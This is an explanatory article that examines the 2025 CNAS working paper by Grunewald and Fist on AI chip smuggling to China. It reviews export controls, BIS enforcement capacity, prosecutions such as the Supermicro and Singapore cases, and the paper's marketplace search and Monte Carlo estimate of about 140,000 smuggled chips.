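# The 2025 CNAS Report on AI Chip Smuggling to China

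## The report, the export controls and the agency that enforces them

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) is a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist on the smuggling of American-designed AI chips into China. An AI chip, often called a GPU (graphics processing unit), is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia makes almost all of the smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the paper on 11 June 2025, about a month after members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill on the same problem. Grunewald works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Fist directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress and is an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded the project. CNAS takes no institutional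 positions, so the conclusions are Grunewald and Fist's own.

The 2025 CNAS report concludes that smuggling has probably reached a scale that significantly undermines American efforts to limit China's access to advanced AI. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It argues that the true number is poorly known, partly because the agency that enforces the rules is too small to determine it, so government and industry should begin by collecting better information.

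This was their second estimate of how many chips were being smuggled. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, their October 2023 CNAS paper, gave a 50 percent chance that smugglers would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024 if someone made a concerted effort. By 2025 they thought press reports showed that such an effort was under way. Even so, the new median is about eleven times the old threshold. So large a revision, based mostly on news stories and online advertisements, suggests that this kind of evidence supports only a rough estimate of the total.

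A smuggler typically sets up a shell company (a firm with little or no real business, used to hide who the buyer is) in a third country and buys chips there. The shell company then re-exports the chips to China. Re-export means shipping US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. This is a form of diversion, in which goods leave the seller legally but end up with a buyer or in a country that is not allowed to have them.

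### What the rules forbid and allow

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or users without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS issued its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, cutting China off from the A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that Chinese firms had been free to buy and stockpile. The faster H100 came out in March 2023, after the ban, so it was never legal to sell in China.

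Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the same two chips that complied with the rules and were, according to Grunewald and Fist, only 10 to 30 percent slower. BIS banned both in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for sale in China under the tightened rules, but the Trump administration blocked that too in April 2025. The restriction lasted about three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and the CNAS paper came out midway through that period.

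The government then relaxed the controls considerably. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and BIS turned this into a rule five weeks later. Under BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The applicant has to show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* also reports that sales are capped at half the number of chips sold in the United States and that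 the government takes up to 25 percent of the revenue. BIS's January announcement does not mention Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200.

Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 show approvals for 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Roughly 272,000 of those were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged Chinese military backing. But the tables, dated 11 May, carry the status "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

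Much of the delay came from Beijing. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries, in August, under Chinese import licences that kept most of each company's American allowance outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped, without explaining why or for how long. Commerce had finalised a further AI export rule the day before (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*), but later that week it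 was still citing the January rule as the basis of its H200 licensing. At the end of November 2026 a Chinese company could in principle get a licensed H200, but Nvidia was not shipping any.

The export controls depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chip is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or certain other restricted countries, wherever that company operates. The requirement dates from 17 November 2023. Its status became unclear in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule absorbed it into a worldwide licence requirement, and more so in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters wondered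 whether the older requirement had lapsed as well, and BIS answered that it had not.

Quartz (2026) describes the practical worry that Chinese AI companies had obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia without the required licences. Buying and running a chip through a Malaysian subsidiary may break the same rules as smuggling one into Shenzhen, but Grunewald and Fist's estimate covers only chips that enter China.

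### Precedent and incentive

Before discussing specific cases, Grunewald and Fist give two reasons to expect smuggling. One is the past smuggling of US chips to Russia. According to customs data from the newspaper Nikkei Asia, shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine and sanctions multiplied. The traders were rarely penalized, since most were outside US jurisdiction.

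An elevenfold rise in a year is good evidence that traders in China will handle American chips in defiance of US rules when there is demand. It is weaker evidence about AI chips being smuggled into China, because the Russian trade was in conventional chips and ran out of China. A server with eight H100s also costs well over $200,000 and comes from a short list of manufacturers, which should make it easier to track than a box of ordinary components. Grunewald and Fist also cite a closer parallel, in which the chips were going to China. A 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found Chinese military bodies and state-owned defence companies acquiring American chips despite rules on who could have them and for what purpose. But neither example shows how many AI chips are smuggled, and a long history of evasion is as compatible with 10,000 a year as with 200,000.

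The other reason is the incentive to smuggle. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware is public. Only two used Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the best banned chip trained models about seven times as fast as the best chip that could legally be exported to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese-made chip, which also had poorer software.

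The other twenty models may have been trained on legally purchased chips. Their developers could have used A100s bought before October 2022, A800s or H800s bought before October 2023, or H20s. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which drew worldwide attention at the turn of 2025, on H800s that Grunewald and Fist treat as legal purchases. The sample may also miss models trained on smuggled chips, because it includes only models whose developers disclosed their hardware, and a company that used smuggled chips would have good reason not to disclose them.

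The incentive argument does establish that there is demand. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money was not the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Grunewald and Fist quote this to show that the controls have an effect, and it does. But it is a little hard to reconcile with their description of a black market where chips are plentiful and the premium is modest, since a company with money could presumably have bought chips there.

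The sevenfold gap is also out of date. It compares the specifications of the H100 and the H20, and licences for the H200 would close most of it. In practice, Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's halt have kept legal supply far below what Chinese companies asked for, and Blackwell chips are faster still. Buyers in late 2026 therefore still have reasons to look outside legal channels, though somewhat different ones from those of 2024.

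### Why hard data are scarce

Grunewald and Fist discuss why there isn't more of a paper trail if so many chips were crossing the border. They use "detailed data" to mean information that leads straight to enforcement: the exporter's name, the identities of the people in the deal, and the devices' serial numbers.

The chip companies are best placed to collect this information, but the law gives them little reason to. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but reportedly it is usually reluctant to. In December 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged BIS to be bolder and to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they ignore red flags and diversion follows.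 Sellers currently face fairly little legal risk if they do the required minimum, and may learn something unwelcome if they investigate further.

Nvidia denies that it gains from smuggling and has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". The claim has some merit. As Grunewald and Fist note, rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend the ban to the countries chips pass through, and Nvidia would then lose legitimate customers. But a wider ban is a distant threat shared by the whole industry, while a sales team that turns away a doubtful order loses the revenue that quarter.

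Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also reportedly restrict BIS's investigations inside China, where the evidence ends up. Outside researchers have very successfully traced chips smuggled into Russia, but they relied on Ukrainian soldiers to recover weapons containing the chips. Nobody is recovering chips from Chinese data centres for researchers to trace, and anyone in China who helped would risk retaliation from the state.

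Grunewald and Fist conclude that a shortage of detailed data does not prove that no smuggling is happening. They are right, but the shortage also makes an estimate that is too high as hard to correct as one that is too low.

### An outmatched agency

BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist report that this budget had fallen in real terms over seven years while the bureau's workload grew. Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia. One of them handled investigations, inspections and company outreach for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, the bureau reportedly employed two Mandarin speakers.

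Against this the authors set the smugglers' earnings. They take 100,000 chips a year, at about $30,000 each, and a markup of 30 percent, which is the median premium over list price in the press reports they collected:

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.30 = $900 million

That is a little over 16 times $55 million, so the CNAS report concludes that smugglers can probably spend more than fifteen times as much on smuggling as BIS can on enforcing the AI chip controls.

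The $900 million profit figure and the $55 million enforcement budget are not directly comparable. The $900 million is gross profit, before the costs of freight, brokers and data-centre space rented to deceive inspectors, and it is spread among many competing traders who do not pool it. It also depends on the paper's own estimate of the trade. At 10,000 chips, the bottom of the estimated range, the profit is $90 million, or about 1.6 times the budget. The $55 million is the bureau's entire enforcement budget, for every controlled product and every country, including Russia, so the part that goes to AI chips must be much smaller. The comparison also omits the Justice Department, which prosecutes export crimes. A second figure in the paper avoids the disputed total but relies on the accuracy of press reports. It puts profits from just three smuggling cases at about $140 million, more than double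 the enforcement budget.

BIS's staffing is stronger evidence that it can't keep up with smugglers than the amount they earned. Setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. With a single officer for the region, BIS will usually be too slow, whether the smugglers earned $90 million or $900 million.

Grunewald and Fist therefore asked Congress to give BIS $313 million, up 64 percent from $191 million. They describe this as the White House's request for fiscal 2026, but the document they cite is the budget submission for fiscal 2025. They argue that the extra $122 million would pay for itself. The law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a case involving 2,100 H100s at $30,000 each could bring in $126 million. They estimate that more than 50 times that many chips were smuggled in 2024.

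The arithmetic is fine, but treating the result as a revenue forecast assumes that BIS finds the culprit, imposes the maximum penalty and collects it. The report's precedent is Seagate, which agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. Seagate is a large American business with a reputation and assets to protect. A shell company in Malaysia set up to place one order has neither, and will probably be gone by the time a penalty notice arrives. The money would have to come mainly from chip makers, server makers and established distributors, which BIS has been reluctant to charge without evidence that they knew about the smuggling.

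The $313 million was a request, not the amount BIS had to spend in fiscal 2026. The Senate bill for fiscal 2027 contains $414.2 million for the bureau, according to the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is more than double the $191 million of 2025, but the bill is not law. Its text, the committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), is a draft for markup time-stamped 12 November 2026. The summary's entry for BIS gives no headcount, so it is unclear whether Southeast Asia would get a second officer.

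David Peters, the Commerce Department's enforcement chief, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February that the government was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Penalties for export violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Larger fines support the claim that enforcement can pay for itself, but the slowdown in outreach gives companies less help in spotting suspicious buyers, as they are expected to do.

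Money is not the bureau's only constraint. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to an export control list since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Adding a company costs very little, so a shortage of funds is a poor explanation for the gap.

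## Reported smuggling cases and the routes through Southeast Asia

Little enforcement data is available, so Grunewald and Fist relied mostly on journalists' interviews with the people moving the chips to learn about smuggling routes. In 2023, the journalists found tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that may have been left over from before the ban. By 2024, brokers described orders for hundreds or thousands of H100s. These orders are better evidence of smuggling because H100s were never legal to sell in China. More recent stories also involve Blackwell chips.

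### How the chips travel

Nvidia usually sells its AI chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers. The servers then go to AI companies and cloud providers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. According to Grunewald and Fist, smugglers pose as ordinary customers in this chain, using front companies generally based in East or Southeast Asia, and sometimes re-export the servers under another description. Most of the Chinese sellers whom reporters interviewed said they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and disguised shipments in simple ways, such as labelling them as tea or toys.

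The most detailed case comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which in 2024 interviewed eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and some authorised distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million from a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company hide its nationality by setting up a Malaysian shell company with a website and a business email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there to fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went on to the buyer in China.

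The order works out at $50,000 a chip, well above the $30,000 that Grunewald and Fist use as a typical price, but the buyer was paying for whole servers and presumably for the broker's help. The rented data centre is the most important detail, because an inspector who finds all the servers there can confirm only that they haven't been moved yet.

The New York Times reported on another smuggler, who handled an order worth $103 million. People in the trade told the Financial Times that traders in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia often send Nvidia chips or Supermicro servers to Hong Kong, then move them over the border into Shenzhen. Some chips may enter China separately from servers. Chinese retailers advertise servers from Chinese manufacturers such as Inspur that contain banned Nvidia chips, which suggests that someone is smuggling in the cards or modules and assembling the servers in China.

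One smuggler told The Information that he got thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. Supermicro has responded to reports of smuggling by saying it follows all US export control requirements.

Anonymous smugglers may exaggerate their success, and outsiders can't check the Malaysian case because the CNAS report doesn't name the buyer. But reporters at several outlets heard about much the same methods, and American prosecutors have since described them in criminal cases.

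### The Singapore fraud case

The CNAS report also cites a criminal case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, and a Chinese national, Li Ming, with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia. The transactions came to $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025). About $250 million involved Wei and Woon and $140 million involved Li, according to a court report on Singapore Law Watch.

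Grunewald and Fist date the arrests to January 2025, which looks like a mistake. Prosecutors first charged the men on 27 February, according to Singapore Law Watch, and the paper's endnote cites a news story from the next day.

Prosecutors originally charged the men with lying to Dell and Supermicro about where the servers would end up. The police had received an anonymous tip about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination. A fraud conviction would show that the defendants deceived their suppliers, which is one step in smuggling, but it wouldn't show that the servers reached China. The CNAS report describes the accusation correctly but lists the case among its evidence of smuggling into China, which the reported charges don't allege.

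The case has moved slowly. In late June 2025, about two weeks after the CNAS paper appeared, prosecutors asked for another eight weeks because the police were still pursuing leads, according to Malay Mail (2025). Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that on 6 July 2026 prosecutors brought nine more charges against Wei, six of fraud and three of money laundering, for a total of 11. Prosecutors allege that Wei, Woon and a fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that a company in the Aperia Group would be the servers' end user. Wei used to run the group, and three of its companies now face eight fraud charges between them.

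Wei and the companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers say the transactions had to comply with the rules of several countries, and want the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. In July 2026 the cases were still pending, and a pre-trial conference for Wei and the companies was due on 14 August.

### What Nvidia's Singapore revenue can show

According to Nvidia's accounts, Singapore made up 18 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, after a sharp rise that followed the ban on the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Fist doubt that the region needed so many chips, since only 300 AI companies had started in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany and 388 in Japan. They infer that a reasonable share of the chips was really going to China.

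An endnote in the same paper undermines this argument. In it, Nvidia explains that Singapore's share looks large because customers handle their billing there, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of the year's revenue. The main text nevertheless calls the 18 percent "exports to Singapore".

Billing data show where the customer receives the invoice. A multinational can pay through its Singapore office and have the goods delivered to Taiwan or the United States. A jump in Singapore billing therefore shows that more buyers are paying from Singapore, possibly for ordinary tax or accounting reasons, but not that any chips went there or to China.

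Nvidia's 2 percent figure doesn't rule out diversion either. The company's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so 2 percent is $2.6 billion, enough to buy more than 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Shipping data also usually cover only the first delivery. If a server goes from a factory to Malaysia and then to Shenzhen, it doesn't count as a shipment to Singapore.

The Singapore fraud case might not appear in the 18 percent either. The defendants allegedly bought their servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus, and Nvidia would normally have recorded the chips inside as sales to those manufacturers, wherever it billed them.

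The number of AI start-ups is also a poor measure of how many chips a region needs. Most chips go into data centres, which can serve customers in other countries, and demand for cloud computing in Southeast Asia is growing, according to the CNAS paper's appendix. Some of those customers are Chinese. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips used this way never have to enter China, so even accurate figures for deliveries to the region would not show how many chips smugglers took out of it.

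The evidence on Russia that Grunewald and Fist cite is better than the evidence on Southeast Asia because it tracks goods rather than invoices. Senate investigators found that imports from American chip companies into Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine. The nearest equivalent for Southeast Asia would be customs records of servers entering and leaving Malaysia or Thailand, compared with the number running in each country's data centres.

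### American prosecutions

US prosecutors have brought several cases since the CNAS paper appeared. The largest became public on 19 March 2026, when they unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the company's general manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors say the three routed servers with banned H200 and B200 (Blackwell) chips to Chinese buyers through an unnamed Southeast Asian company, as Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing.

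The $2.5 billion figure that news stories often attach to this smuggling case is the approximate value of the servers bought in the alleged operation in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They allege that the servers passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, where people repackaged them and sent them on with false documents. This closely matches the chain in the CNAS report, except that the alleged conspirators included senior people at the manufacturer.

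Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea became public on 9 October. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea is much stronger evidence than an anonymous interview, because a court can punish him for the crimes he admitted. But it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

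In a separate case from March 2026, prosecutors accuse three people of buying servers from a California hardware company in the names of Thai companies and planning to send them through Thailand to China. The Justice Department says the conspiracy began around May 2023. If so, smugglers were already using Southeast Asian front companies several months before BIS banned the A800 and H800. Prosecutors in Florida have also charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

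### Megaspeed

The allegations about Megaspeed are at a much earlier stage. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based data-centre company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether it was sending chips to China, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. At the start of December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

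Besides small shell companies, Grunewald and Fist had already considered a route like this, in which smugglers run a real cloud business in a third country, buy large numbers of chips for it and send some of them to China. They estimated about a one-in-five chance that this route was in use on a large scale in 2024. If prosecutors prove that Megaspeed worked this way, that estimate will look too low. Such a company would be harder to expose than a shell company because it has real data centres and a plausible reason to order thousands of chips.

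On 12 November 2026, the chairmen of three House committees asked for a second time that Nvidia and Commerce officials appear before them, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). A week later, House Democrats began their own inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's investigation of Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). The New York Times had reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given permission. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

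Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, but that the servers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. He said Nvidia eventually "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but was still investigating the company and its affiliates.

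### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, a few weeks before the CNAS paper came out, Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. He had professed certainty about this for years, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). Singapore had already charged three men, and prosecutors now allege that smugglers were sending hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers to China that month. Huang also told senators that he had learned of the government's investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). An investigation isn't proof, and Huang may have known nothing about the servers in the March 2026 case, but "no evidence" was a much stronger claim than Nvidia had grounds to make.

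On 1 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath, in a closed interview with House committees, that some chips had been diverted to China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). Two days later, he said publicly at a Senate hearing that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and never knowingly diverted chips, and that the smuggling happened far down the supply chain, among its "customers' customers' customer".

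This reasonably describes the Malaysian case, in which a broker and a shell company stood between Nvidia and the real buyer. It is less convincing for the largest orders. Grunewald and Fist note that these often involve negotiations between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia would at least know who claimed to be buying the chips. Nvidia certainly knew who Megaspeed was. Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, which Nvidia had disputed, but he did not estimate how many chips smugglers had taken.

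### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025, a month after the CNAS paper appeared, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia would need a permit. The rule took effect immediately and also covers chips that only pass through the country. It gives Malaysian officials grounds to stop a shipment under their own law instead of relying on American rules.

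The rule should hinder companies that openly declare the servers they ship. It will do less to stop smugglers who label servers as toys, since they won't apply for a permit and customs officers would have to find the servers by inspection. Smugglers could also move to another country, as the Thai and Japanese routes in these cases suggest.

### From cases to totals

Sun's guilty plea and Huang's testimony leave little doubt that American AI chips have reached China illegally, and press reports and prosecutions show how smugglers could use Southeast Asian companies to get them there. Estimating the total number of chips from these cases is much harder. The CNAS report's summary says that six news outlets found evidence of "tens to hundreds of thousands" of smuggled chips in 2024, but the $120 million and $103 million orders together come to only about 4,500 chips at $50,000 each. The higher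 figures depend on estimates by people in the trade, such as a Chinese start-up founder who thought there were more than 100,000 H100s in China.

Reported cases can at least set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Prosecutors say one operation sent $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. At $50,000 a chip, those servers would contain about 10,000 chips, or fewer if H200 and B200 servers cost more. That is close to the bottom of the CNAS range for all of 2024. If prosecutors are right, a total as low as 10,000 is hard to believe for 2025, although the case is weaker evidence about 2024.

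The reported cases are an even weaker guide to how much of the smuggling goes through Southeast Asia. American prosecutors find it easiest to bring cases when a suspect or seller is in the United States, and journalists depend on smugglers who are willing to talk. A single BIS officer covers the whole region, so many operations there could go unnoticed. Smuggling through Japan, Taiwan or India could also go unnoticed. In India, Bloomberg found that a pharmaceutical company had supplied Russia with nearly 9,000 AI chips in six months. Nobody has published a count of smuggled chips by route, so Southeast Asia could account for nearly all of them or for much less.

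## Online listings and the estimate of 140,000 chips

The reported cases give only a minimum, so Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate the rest. They looked at Chinese sellers' online listings, then built a statistical model from the number of sellers and the order sizes in press reports. The model gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024.

### The marketplace search

Grunewald and Fist ran automated searches on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people often use as an informal marketplace; JD.com, China's second-largest online retailer; and Taobao, the country's largest shopping platform. They searched only for Nvidia's H100 and H200, which no seller could have stockpiled before the controls. They then checked each hit by hand to see whether the seller claimed to have a banned chip. This left 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards.

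Some sellers on Baidu Tieba said how much stock they had. The average was about 1,200 GPUs for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. The paper puts the implied total at around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. It doesn't show the sum, but multiplying the averages by the number of listings gives nearly the same figure:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

This calculation assumes that sellers who didn't mention their stock had as much as those who did, but a trader with 1,200 GPUs has more reason to advertise the number than a trader with eight. Several listings may also offer the same chips, since brokers can advertise other people's stock. At $30,000 each, 98,400 chips would cost nearly $3 billion, a lot for traders on forums and shopping sites to have invested in unsold goods.

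Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". They think some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods, which would make the total too high. They also think the largest deals never appear online, because big buyers can get lower prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating with suppliers further up the chain. That would make the total too low. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market for smuggled chips exists, and 132 listings are enough to support that.

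The listings showed 100,000 chips for sale at one time, whereas the model estimates that 140,000 arrived over a year, so the similarity of the two figures is weaker corroboration than it seems. If sellers really had 100,000 chips in stock and delivered within weeks, as the press reports suggest, the yearly total should be several times higher.

### How the simulation works

A Monte Carlo simulation is useful when someone knows only roughly how large each input is. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the spread of results indicates the uncertainty. The method can't correct a range that was wrong.

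Grunewald and Fist modelled two ways of smuggling chips. In the first, shell companies supply vendors in China with fairly small numbers of chips at a time. The Wall Street Journal had reported in July 2024 that about 70 Chinese sellers were openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and Grunewald and Fist's own search found a similar number. They thought the true number could be half or double that, so they used a 90 percent confidence interval of 38 to 150 vendors. They assumed that each vendor sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month.

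The second pathway runs through real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia. Grunewald and Fist counted about ten suitable companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and assumed that no more than a quarter were smuggling, which gives a range of one to ten front companies. They assumed each one orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, since larger orders would attract news coverage, and diverts 40 to 99 percent of them. These ranges are mostly guesses about what smugglers could do without being caught.

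The model then assigns a 75 percent chance that only pathway one was in use on a large scale in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that both pathways were. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which the model represents with random noise.

The paper contains no worked example, but its inputs are enough for a rough one. This calculation isn't Grunewald and Fist's. It takes the geometric midpoint of each range, meaning the square root of the lowest value times the highest:

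- Pathway one: 75 vendors × 130 chips × 12 months ≈ 118,000 chips (before rounding the midpoints)
- Pathway two: 3.16 companies × 31,600 chips × 63 percent diverted ≈ 63,000 chips

A typical run would give about 118,000 chips if only pathway one is in use and about 181,000 if both pathways are. The published median of 140,000 lies between the two.

### How much the inputs matter

The result depends mostly on how many chips each vendor sells, because the highest monthly sales figure is almost 60 times the lowest, while the highest number of vendors is about four times the lowest. With 75 vendors, sales of 17 chips each a month come to about 15,000 a year, and sales of 1,000 each a month come to about 900,000.

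The estimate also depends, though less, on the number of vendors. The Journal's reporters verified only 25 of the 70 sellers. If only those 25 were real, the same midpoint for sales would give about 39,000 chips. The choice of midpoint also makes a large difference. With ordinary averages, pathway one would have 94 vendors selling about 508 chips a month each, or more than 570,000 chips a year in total.

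Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a later estimate that reuses part of Grunewald and Fist's model, criticises how they handled sales. Each run of their model applies a single average sales figure to every vendor, so all the vendors do well or badly together. Epoch AI considers the resulting range unrealistically wide. In its own model, sales vary between vendors, but the whole market can still have good and bad years.

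The paper's appendix cites news reports that the average vendor sells about 200 banned chips "per year". At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only about 15,000 chips in total, roughly a ninth of the published median. The model's lowest figure is 17 chips a month, or 204 a year, so the appendix seems to use the same number as both the average in the news reports and the bottom of the model's range.

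The word "average" may be a mistake, and 200 a year may describe a small vendor. The same passage mentions single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If those orders counted towards the average, the reports would have to cover at least 46 vendors to bring it down to 200. The intended figure may also have been 200 a month, which would give about 180,000 chips a year. The paper doesn't settle the question. If the average in the reports was 200 a year, the median depends on vendors having sold far more than journalists found.

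Grunewald and Fist say the estimate could be higher because large professional smugglers may have escaped notice. But they also say journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the reported sales too high. They expect their numbers to underestimate how hard smuggling is, because they focused on ways it could succeed.

The model may also count some chips twice. Pathway one counts sales by vendors in China, and pathway two counts chips leaving cloud companies abroad. If a front company sells chips through those same vendors, the chips are included in both totals. Epoch AI avoids this by treating exports and sales inside China as two ways of measuring the same trade. In Grunewald and Fist's model, double counting can happen only in the fifth of runs that use both pathways, so it probably doesn't change the median much.

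### "At least 100,000"

The paper is inconsistent in how confidently it states the total. It says the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips" entered China in 2024. Elsewhere it says only that the total was more likely than not over 100,000, and its summary gives a range that starts at 10,000. The model supports the weaker statements. Its median is 140,000, and somewhat more than half of its runs are above 100,000, but many are below.

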